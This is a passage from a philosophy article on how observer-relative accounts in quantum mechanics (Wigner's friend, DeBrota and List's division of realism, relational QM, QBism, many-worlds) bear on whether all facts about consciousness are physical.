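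### Observers in quantum theory

Some interpreters of quantum mechanics have considered giving up a single totality of facts for reasons other than consciousness, which may make the move seem less ad hoc. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend inside a laboratory measures a particle and sees a definite result. Eugene Wigner, outside, applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, including the friend, and may describe it as an entangled state that does not single out one result. *Reading Convivial Solipsism* (2026) reports Časlav Brukner's argument that Wigner's facts and the friend's cannot always both be objective. On the view the paper discusses, each observer has one definite experience, but these experiences are not all facts in a single global domain.

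DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, draw a more exact parallel. They start from Bell's theorem, in which two observers far apart each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. Quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations between their results than three assumptions together allow. The assumptions are roughly that neither measurement affects the other (locality), that each observer's choice of what to measure is independent of the particles and of the other observer's choice (measurement independence), and that the results correspond to objective facts (realism).

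DeBrota and List divide realism into four claims. The first is that measurement results correspond to facts of some kind. The other three, which they call "objectivism", are non-fragmentation, one world and *non-relationalism*, the claim that facts hold absolutely rather than relative to something. Together with non-solipsism, locality and measurement independence, these four claims are inconsistent with the predictions of quantum mechanics, but any six of the seven are consistent with them.

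So anyone who keeps the other four must give up part of objectivism, and physicists have explored each way of doing it. In relational quantum mechanics, which Carlo Rovelli pioneered, a result is a fact relative to Alice or relative to Bob. QBism centres on the individual user of quantum theory. One version of it resembles fragmentalism, and in another, due to N. David Mermin, Alice and Bob each have their own world. The better-known "many-worlds" interpretation is not an example, because it describes a single branching reality.

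DeBrota and List suggest only that the problems of consciousness and quantum mechanics have a similar structure and that a similar response might suit both. They do not claim that either explains the other. This gives the radical views about consciousness only a little support. Physicists can keep objectivism by giving up locality, as the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation does, and Tim Maudlin thinks this is the correct lesson of Bell's theorem. Moreover, on Rovelli's view facts can be relative to *any* physical system, even a stone in a universe where nobody feels anything.

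List's second premise requires physical facts to be third-personal. If quantum theory makes physical facts relative to observers, they still meet this requirement by List's test, because "relative to Alice, the result was up" is as true for Bob as it is for Alice. DeBrota and List therefore think that relative facts suit quantum mechanics better than consciousness, since an account of consciousness that used them would still leave out which subject I am. QBism is a more serious challenge to the premise, because its supporters deny that quantum theory is a third-personal description of the external world. A physicalist could use QBism to reject the premise, but would then find it harder to say what the physical world is like apart from anyone's point of view.

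### Are all facts still physical?

If facts are merely relative, D1 needs little change. DeBrota and List compare the relationalist's reality to a look-up table that records what is the case relative to what. The table is the same for everyone, so either all its entries are physical or some are not. A physicalist can say that the physical facts fix every entry, including how the lemon tastes relative to Ann, and the arguments about Mary and zombies continue as before.

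Lipman's subjective facts are different because they also hold without qualification. He concludes that no objective representation can fully capture what it is to be in a conscious state, which is close to D4 read as a claim about understanding. But he does not take this to refute physicalism directly, since it is an open question whether science must represent only objective facts. A physicalist might therefore say that some physical facts are subjective, and reject D2. This reply goes further than Howell or Crane, who hold that the facts are the same from every standpoint even if our ways of learning them differ. It also requires a sense of "physical" that does not depend on what physics as we know it describes.

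If fragmentalism is true, we may not be able to survey all the facts at once, as D1 requires. But we can still ask whether all the facts in each fragment are physical. Ann's fragment contains the impersonal facts and her own first-personal ones, and Ben's contains the same impersonal facts and his. If first-personal facts are not physical, each fragment contains at least one nonphysical fact. So fragmentation makes D1 harder to state but doesn't provide a third possibility.

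The many-worlds theory comes closest to providing one. Every fact in the shared world w could be physical, while Ann's and Ben's worlds each contain further facts that are not. Whether all facts are physical would then depend on whether the question is about w or <w, a>. But List regards both subjective worlds as real, and physicalism is a claim about everything, so on his theory physicalism is false even if every fact in w is physical.
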